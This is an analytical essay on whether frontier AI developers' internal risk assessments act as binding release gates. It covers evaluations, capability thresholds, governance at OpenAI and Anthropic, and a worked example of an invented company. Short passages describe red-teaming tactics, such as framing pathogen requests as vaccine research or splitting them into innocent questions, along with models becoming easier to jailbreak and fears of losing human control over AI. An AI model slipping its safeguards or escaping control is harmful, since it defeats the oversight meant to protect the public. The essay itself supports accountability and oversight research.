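# Can AI risk assessments act as release gatekeepers? Accountability, incentives and the limits of internal review

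## How a frontier model reaches release, and where its risks are assessed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known developers of such models are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and earn money by selling access to them. Before releasing a new model, these companies assess whether it could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the scale of such harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion and the loss of human control over an AI system.

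A risk assessment is an overall judgement of how likely and how severe a model's harms are, given its capabilities and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access or protecting it against theft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages. In the planning stage, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how bad that would be, evaluates the result against the criteria set during planning, and mitigates the risk until it is acceptable. Test scores are one input to the assessment and belong to the analysis stage. A high score on a virology test is a reason to hold back a model only if someone decides beforehand what score is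 too high and afterwards what to do about it.

Most companies' policies cover the risk that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose a developer suspects its next model can do this.

### Training and internal use

Researchers first train the model on a very large body of text and code. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. During training they save copies, called checkpoints, which colleagues can test long before training ends. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) committed to testing for dangerous abilities before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It assigned this testing to a Preparedness team, which would send regular reports and recommendations to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company.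 In the biology example, a report might record that a half-trained checkpoint already corrects mistakes in laboratory protocols better than the last released model did.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already rely on safety cases. OpenAI describes the safety case for AI training as an aspiration that it is building towards.

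OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path to release into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, engineers train and test it in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments without live internet access. Internal deployment begins when OpenAI's employees start to use the model for practical work. They may then connect it to the wider internet, the chat service Slack and the company's code, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The biology model may therefore be in use inside the company, which carries its own risks, before OpenAI has decided whether to release it publicly.

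### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Evaluators can't let a novice build a weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they measure proxies, which are abilities that a person would need to build one. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several for a model aimed at life-science research: open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting problems, questions on biorisk knowledge, a virology test, and tasks on how coronaviruses enter cells. Some developers also run uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model helps people. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, mentions that Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

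Results depend on which version of the model is tested, because a released model refuses many questions about pathogens, and a refusal would hide the ability the team wants to measure. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI therefore planned to test copies without safeguards, including some with extra training for the misuse in question, and to repeat the evaluations on the version with safeguards. OpenAI meant to set the level of security using the scores without safeguards, which indicate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The scores with safeguards indicate what an ordinary user could get out of the product.

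OpenAI explains in its governance framework that a low test score can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, but a high score on a proxy does not establish that it has. A low score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because better tools and prompting may later draw more out of the same model. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on real ability, and checks the scores against outside experts' views and red teams' findings.

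Red-teaming means trying to elicit harmful behavior from a model. A biologist on a red team might present a request about a pathogen as vaccine research, or split it into ten innocent-looking questions. For its 2024 model GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They had access for several months to snapshots of the model from different stages of training, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

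### Thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how test results affect its safeguards and decisions. The company sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability at which it says it will require stronger safeguards. Under this "if-then" rule, a model that reaches the threshold must have those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) labels the threshold in the biology example High. A model reaches it if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if it exceeds what the same person could have got with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not reach the threshold. OpenAI commits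 not to deploy a model at this level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must do more first, and the decision to release depends on what counts as enough. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It ran further evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

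The policy wordings that METR collected show that companies set different biological thresholds. Anthropic's threshold, in the version of its policy that METR quotes, was significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. On a literal reading, a model that could help a student to grow a pathogen but not to spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind asks whether low- to medium-resourced actors would gain enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which requires estimating damage as well as measuring help.

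If the biology model crosses the line, the developer might add a classifier, a program that scans conversations and blocks dangerous ones, and let only researchers whose identity it has checked see the blocked material. It would also tighten security around the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could remove the refusals. Testers then try to break these protections, and the developer can change the product in response to what they find. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of adjusting how two models refused high-risk requests after tests showed that they had become easier to jailbreak, or trick past their safeguards. He thinks the change only partly fixed the problem.

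### The written assessment, the decision and the release

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's staff write up the evidence in a capabilities report and a safeguards report. The Decoder, a technology news site, described these reports as the basis for approving new models. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold.

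Two other documents go to people outside this circle. OpenAI prepares a Model Report to meet European and Californian rules, and a company publishes a system card with a model to report its tests, safeguards and risk findings. In the GPT-6.2 system card, for instance, OpenAI reported that both models in the family met the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. A system card comes out at launch, so outside readers learn the reasons for a release only after the company has decided on it.

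Developers release many models in stages. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber, which looks for weaknesses in software and works out how to attack them, to a few vetted customers. It planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone approved for its advanced security tier, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A developer worried about biological risks can similarly start with known research institutions, and OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6.

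After launch, automated classifiers flag suspicious use and human reviewers investigate it. OpenAI commits to assessing the model again and updating its Model Report where European law applies if a serious incident, or further training that changes the model's abilities, materially undermines the case for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether the report needs updating.

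### The origin and spread of safety frameworks

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. METR's *Published company policies* now lists nine versions of it, the latest numbered 3.4. OpenAI's beta framework followed on 18 December 2023. It allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, a simpler rule than the present one. OpenAI has since revised that framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that another rewrite was under way. In May 2026 the company had also published the governance framework, which it presented as an account of how its practices fit the new legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework remaining the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

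In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. A separate METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories that had published no policy, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Not all twelve published policies contained the whole if-then rule. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

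The picture is similar among leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used a panel of outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had not.

### The developer as its own examiner

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve developers and finds their commitments too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or check later whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median.

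Vagueness matters more because the developer's own staff resolve it. In the biology example, they decide how much help to a novice is "meaningful", choose the tests, judge whether the results meet the threshold and determine whether the safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently". The developer earns money if the answer is favourable. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, objected to this arrangement after Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. They welcomed the disclosure, but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond. They point out that makers of food and medicines are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety.

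Developers have practical reasons to make the first assessment themselves, since they hold the checkpoints and training data and employ the engineers who built the model. Outsiders see these things only by agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed such agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. OpenAI has also slowed its own business by pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But in a lawsuit also filed that November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company has an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The courts have yet to test that allegation, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra counts against it. However, OpenAI wrote the standard that the model did not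 meet and will judge when a later version meets it.

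## What makes an assessment a gate rather than advice or a record

A release gate is a review whose adverse finding stops, delays or changes a release that would otherwise have gone ahead as planned. If the company would have added the same safeguard or missed the same launch date anyway, the review did not act as a gate in that case, however thorough it was.

Companies in other industries have held "stage-gate" meetings for decades to decide whether to continue developing a product, but many of these meetings decide very little. Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), writing for the consultancy McKinsey, found that at most organisations the meetings only review how mature the product is, and that staff treat them as formalities. University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, a digest of research on product development, lists tough decision points "where projects really do get killed" among best practices.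 It also recommends measuring whether a company's gates are effective.

### Five conditions

A safety review works as a gate if it meets five conditions:

1. The reviewers finish before the company decides on the release.
2. Some result that they could realistically get would count against release.
3. That result binds the decision-maker, or reliably changes what the decision-maker does.
4. Nobody alters the rule to fit the result.
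5. Someone other than the decision-maker can check the first four.

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to launch a model on 1 June. In January it adopts a rule about biological risk. Novices will attempt a set of harmless laboratory tasks, half the novices with the model and half with only a search engine. If the group with the model completes at least twice as many tasks as the other group, Larkfield will delay the launch until it has stronger safeguards. When the trial ends on 10 May, the group with the model has completed 2.4 times as many. The review is a gate in this version, so the chief executive postpones the launch by two months while engineers build a classifier. The board sees the rule, the data and the decision.

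Suppose instead that the trial overruns and the results arrive on 15 June, two weeks after the launch. Larkfield can still withdraw the model, and Ziosi and colleagues include recall among the proper responses to unacceptable risk. But anyone who wanted the model's help with a pathogen has already had two weeks to get it. A company can cause the same failure less visibly by announcing a date and signing up customers before the reviewers report, because it has then effectively decided to release.

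A review can also finish on time and have no way to fail a model. If Larkfield treated a low ratio as proof of safety and a high one as a reason to repeat the trial with different novices, it could keep running trials until it got a low ratio. Newman and colleagues write that a developer's plan for a model nearing an intolerable threshold must "include saying no". Some industries state the failing result as a number. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

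Even a clear failing result may have no effect. Larkfield's chief executive could read the figure of 2.4 and still launch on 1 June. Even if she has the right to overrule the reviewers, they constrain her in practice if she has accepted all of their last twenty objections. But a habit of accepting objections is weaker than an obligation to accept them, because she may break that habit for the release that is worth the most money.

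The company could also raise the limit to 2.5 after seeing the result, or keep the limit and exclude the three most successful novices as outliers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for setting limits in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. It concedes that a fixed limit gives the company more reason to seek a lower estimate. The ban on alterations therefore has to cover the choice of tests, participants and analysis too. The paper also suggests having a different assessor judge how much a model helps with each of acquiring, growing and releasing a pathogen, which makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

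Finally, suppose that only the chief executive and two subordinates know the ratio. When Larkfield announces that the model passed, nobody else can tell whether the figure was 2.4 or 1.4, or whether the rule existed in January. A review could still hold a company back without anyone being able to confirm it, but a decision-maker who knows that nobody will check can drop the other conditions without consequence. A board committee or an outside auditor can do the checking, as long as they see the original documents. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a feature that helps with this, in software for testing business AI systems that answer from a client's own documents. On every run, the software saves the test data and the rules with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, so an auditor can later establish which rule applied that day.

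### Vetoes, advice, records and justifications

A veto is a power to stop a release, whereas a gate is a review that affects one. Someone can hold a veto and never use it, or use it for reasons unrelated to safety. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that regulators should be able to block releases and internal deployments with unacceptable risks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). That power would be part of a gate only if the regulator received evidence before the launch and had a standard for judging it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines these elements in what it calls "release gate regulation". A regulator would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a risky model, and could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

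The recipient of advice can disregard it, even when it is timely and damning. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in this position. The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI's leadership decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that OpenAI requests some evaluations and safeguards but demands none. They also point out that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but this is weaker evidence because it would be true of even the strictest policy. The filibuster clause is better evidence, because OpenAI wrote it to settle who prevails in a disagreement. The framework does allow a release to be refused, but it gives the power to reverse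 the leadership's decision to the board rather than the reviewer.

Anthropic's policy, in the version quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share a decision to proceed with the board, and with a trust that oversees the company's mission, "before moving forward". The board and the trust could therefore check the decision before the company acted on it, but the quoted text did not require their consent.

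A compliance record shows that staff carried out the required steps. It can be complete and accurate even if it had no effect on the release. If Larkfield's policy requires only that a trial take place before launch, a trial with a ratio of 2.4 satisfies it as well as one with a ratio of 1.4.

A justification written afterwards starts from the decision and gathers reasons for it. Larkfield's chief executive might settle on the launch on 1 May and then ask staff to explain why 2.4 is acceptable. Their paper could look like a risk assessment and could even be correct, but they were never free to reach the opposite conclusion. Written reasons are not suspect in themselves. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards require organisations to record and review their results. In safety-critical fields, the developer must often also show that it could not reasonably have reduced the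 risk further before release. Whether such a document is part of a gate depends on when it was written and what its writers were free to conclude.

### How much a review can change

The effects of a review range from cancellation to no change at all. Each can also have a cause unrelated to the review.

| Effect | What the company does | How it could happen without a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Never releases the model | A better model was about to replace it |
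| Delay | Releases it later | Engineers had already missed the date |
| Restricted access | Offers it to fewer users, or with fewer functions | The company lacked the computing power to serve everyone |
| Added safeguards | Releases it on time with more protection | The safeguards were already on the schedule |
| No change | Releases it as planned | Nobody acted on the findings |

The order reflects how much of the planned release the company gives up, which may differ from how much the risk falls. A good classifier can prevent more harm than a six-week delay followed by the launch of an unchanged model. There are also many options in the middle of the scale. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of publishing a model's weights, lists hosted access, early release to selected users and weights with built-in safeguards as alternatives to withholding the weights entirely.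 With hosted access, users send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers.

Safety frameworks differ in what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers, such as Meta, use thresholds as tripwires, so that crossing one leads to an outcome such as "do not release". Anthropic and OpenAI mainly use them to require stricter protection at each higher level, so their gates will probably lead to many added safeguards and few cancelled releases.

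Even if a company cancels a release, it may still use the model internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees had discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

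### Inferring a gate from the outside

Outsiders usually see launches and cancellations but not the reviews behind them. A company that never cancels a release may have a review too weak to stop one, or developers who fix problems early because they expect a strict review. Larkfield's engineers, knowing of the January rule, might remove papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data. The trial would then give a ratio of 1.3, and the launch would go ahead on 1 June. The public would not see that the gate had changed the model's training months earlier.

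A publicised cancellation also doesn't prove that safety concerns stopped the release, because the model may have been too expensive to run or too similar to a rival's. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), but only OpenAI knows what else it considered. Caution can also serve a company's interests. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

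Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far one event should change an observer's mind. All the numbers here are invented. The observer starts with a 50% belief that a company's review binds. If it does, the company has a 0.40 probability of cancelling a release in a given year. If it does not, the probability is 0.15, because companies also cancel products for commercial reasons. After a year with a cancellation:

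P(binds | cancellation) = (0.50 × 0.40) / (0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.15) = 0.200 / 0.275 ≈ 73%

After a year without one:

P(binds | no cancellation) = (0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.85) = 0.300 / 0.725 ≈ 41%

Neither outcome comes close to settling the question. The quiet year changes the observer's belief less because most companies of both kinds have quiet years. Three quiet years in a row would lower that belief to about 26% if the years were independent evidence, but they probably aren't, because a company whose developers fix problems early would be quiet every year for the same reason.

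The calculation also assumes that binding reviews produce more cancellations, but they could produce fewer if developers fix problems early. If a binding review made developers so careful that the yearly probability of a cancellation fell to 0.10, below the 0.15 for other companies, a cancellation would lower the observer's belief that the review is binding from 50% to 40%. An observer therefore learns little from counting cancellations without knowing something about what happened before the review.

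Minutes of the release meeting could be better evidence, because some minutes are much more likely if the company's reviews are binding than if they aren't. Suppose that 60% of cancellations at companies with binding reviews leave minutes showing that the launch was ready, that executives wanted it and that the adverse finding changed their minds. Suppose the share at other companies is 10% rather than zero, because people can write minutes with later readers in mind. An observer who put the probability of binding reviews at 73% after the cancellation would raise it to about 94% after reading such minutes.

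Dated drafts would show whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing the scores, or softened the findings before they appeared in the system card. A list of the reviewers' past recommendations would show how often leadership overruled them. If reviewers objected to ten launches and all ten went ahead, that would suggest the assessment was only advice. If they never objected, the reviewers may have been timid or the developers careful, so one would also need evidence of problems that developers fixed in anticipation of review.

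The cost to a company is informative because cancelling an unprofitable product is easy, but outsiders find that cost hard to measure. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reported that he argued six weeks was substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. He also wrote of "costly delays" to launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

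techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date. Its author nevertheless believes that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He doubts that it cost much, since the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news. But he admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence either way. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Anthropic's wider record as mixed: sometimes it accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing, sometimes it does not, and sometimes circumstances force its hand.

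Even if the delay were fully proven, it would show little about Anthropic's release gate. The company postponed a training run after raising its own standards, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. No reviewer had ruled against a model that was otherwise ready to launch.

### Benefits, discretion and the duty to give reasons

One objection to gates is that a release decision should weigh benefits as well as risks, which a mechanical rule cannot do. A model that helps novices with laboratory work may also help researchers develop vaccines, and one that finds weaknesses in software can help the people who repair it. Withholding a model may also achieve little if a similar one is already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts much of this objection. It recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, mainly because estimates of AI risk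 are still unreliable. It also expects companies to consider their rivals' plans.

However, a decision-maker can have discretion within limits. The same paper describes two thresholds that British nuclear regulators use for a member of the public's yearly risk of death. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. They can use their own judgement, but have to defend it. For AI, the paper suggests that crossing a threshold could trigger extra evaluations or notice to the board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

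A duty to give reasons also restricts discretion. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes a release memorandum that states the period under consideration and the groups who might misuse the model. For each group, it would estimate the chance of getting access with and without the release, and give the evidence that access would lead to harm. It would also specify what would reopen the decision. Where a company justifies a release by its benefit to defenders, the paper proposes tying the release to concrete milestones, such as tested software patches.

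European rules already require developers to give some reasons for proceeding. This requirement has little force if nobody can reject a bad reason, and a company with good writers can defend almost any decision. It is most useful when the decision-maker has to commit to a claim that could later prove wrong. Under that kind of requirement, Larkfield's chief executive could still launch at a ratio of 2.4. But before 1 June she would have to explain to the board why the benefits outweighed the risk, and name the evidence that would make her withdraw the model. In September the board could check whether that evidence had appeared.

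## Who can refuse a release, and who can change the rule

A decision right is the formal authority to approve, refuse or overrule a release. At Larkfield the chief executive held it, so she could decide how much weight to give the trial result of 2.4. Real companies divide this authority among several people and committees. They can also rewrite the policy that those people apply, and a company that can easily change its threshold has little need to overrule the people applying it.

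### How OpenAI decides

The Safety Advisory Group has influence well before a launch. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI sets capability thresholds to match them. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

For a covered model, staff run automated tests and send the group a report. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.

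None of these options is a recommendation to abandon the model. The group also promises to keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. At Larkfield, such a group would probably respond to the ratio of 2.4 by proposing a classifier or a shorter list of customers. That makes sense if the smaller measure is enough, but it makes the reviewers' task finding a way to release the model.

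The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject it or, under the filibuster clause, decide without it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI blog post from November 2026, describes the group's role more loosely, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The post does not amend the framework, but its wording leaves it unclear whether the group still sees every frontier release.

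### The board committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee ranks above OpenAI's leadership. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware each set conditions before agreeing not to object.

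The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has stayed within the company's risk thresholds. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Delaware's attorney general also described a power to stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

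The California terms also require the committee's members and the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information it regularly gets. The nonprofit's board alone appoints and can remove the company's directors, so it could act if the company ignored the committee.

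The committee's veto does not yet make it a gatekeeper, because the memorandum does not oblige it to stop a model that fails a threshold. The memorandum allows the committee to be stricter than the thresholds but sets no standard for when it should intervene. The committee could approve every model that management proposed without breaking any of the published terms.

There is some evidence that the committee does intervene. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also caused delays. He reported no pushback.

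Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later sworn testimony about two delays provides some evidence, although the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter also described requests that nobody resisted, so his account does not show what would happen if management wanted to launch anyway.

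The committee's capacity is also a problem, because its members are part-time directors and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the committee's other members were reviewing releases by a company they helped direct. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition meant to reduce this overlap. Within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board. Ten months into that year, OpenAI had not named the second such director.

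The approval right covers only "safety and security" matters, and OpenAI has also not explained publicly what counts as one. A narrow reading might include the launch of a model but exclude how engineers test it beforehand. The campaign suggests that OpenAI publish the contract and the September 2024 board resolution that first set out the committee's authority.

### What other developers publish

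Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, quoted earlier, the chief executive shared the final decision with an officer designated as responsible for safety, whereas OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

Outsiders often find it harder to tell who decides at other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI first published in December 2025, reports that most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It also reports that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

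The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it and 100% if the framework meets it to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may"). The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The overall score is the average of the four area scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, about 34%, with area scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%.

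The governance score bears most directly on who can refuse a release, because it covers decision-making roles, internal challenge, audit and board oversight.

| Company | Published authority over risk | Governance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board and trust hear before launch (version 2.2) | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Advisory group recommends; leadership decides; board committee can halt a release | 35% | 33% |
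| Microsoft | Mentions a role similar to an executive risk officer, with little detail | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | Describes no executive risk officer | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | Describes no executive risk officer | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Describes no executive risk officer | 12% | 20% |

The overall ranking can mislead readers about whether anyone at a company can refuse a release. Meta ranks above Microsoft because it explains in more detail how a model could cause a catastrophe, although Microsoft scores higher on governance. Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying each other. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. The equivalent figure for analysing and evaluating risks is 39%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do this well.

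The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure what a company has written, so a careful company that writes little can score below a careless one that writes a lot. They also measure whether a commitment exists, so a company earns credit for a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Every score depends on judgement, although two other researchers reviewed the initial scores. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. A low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't hold a company to its policy than that the company behaves badly.

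### When a rule binds its author

Even a clear rule with a named decision-maker may not hold if the company can change it. Suppose that Larkfield's chief executive wants to launch on 1 June despite the ratio of 2.4. She can break the company's rule openly, or rewrite it first. Let V be the value of launching on time, B the cost of breaking the rule and R the cost of rewriting it. If she considers only these costs, the rule stops her when V is smaller than both of the others:

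V < min(B, R)

Suppose launching on time is worth $80 million, and the executive deciding whether to launch can rewrite the release rule. Breaking the rule would cost $200 million in fines and lost customers, while rewriting it would cost $5 million in staff time and bad publicity. She rewrites the rule and launches. Doubling the fine would not change her decision, because rewriting the rule avoids the fine.

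Larkfield could have promised in January that any change to the rule would apply only to models whose testing had not yet begun. A change made in May would then not have affected the June launch. But the chief executive could try to change that promise too, so someone outside the company must be able to enforce it.

OpenAI can change its definition of a dangerous model more easily than it can remove its safety committee's power to stop its release. Its memorandum with California's attorney general requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes about it. It places no such conditions on changes to the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, which define a dangerous model. However, the notice requirement does not oblige OpenAI to obtain the attorney general's consent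 before changing the committee's authority. The attorney general could still object that the memorandum promises the committee "will continue to have" that authority.

Law has mainly increased the penalties for breaking a rule. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating that law, told Fortune (2026) that complying means adopting a plan "of your choice", "changing it as needed", and not violating or lying about it. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged, under other statutes, that OpenAI had failed to follow its own internal policies. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an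 OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by putting fewer promises in the document that the law enforces. The campaign Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing this in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under SB 53. According to the campaign, the document leaves out the Preparedness Framework's rule that development stops at the Critical level, and does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also applies mainly to models that OpenAI deploys externally. When OpenAI published the document, it said that the Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law required.

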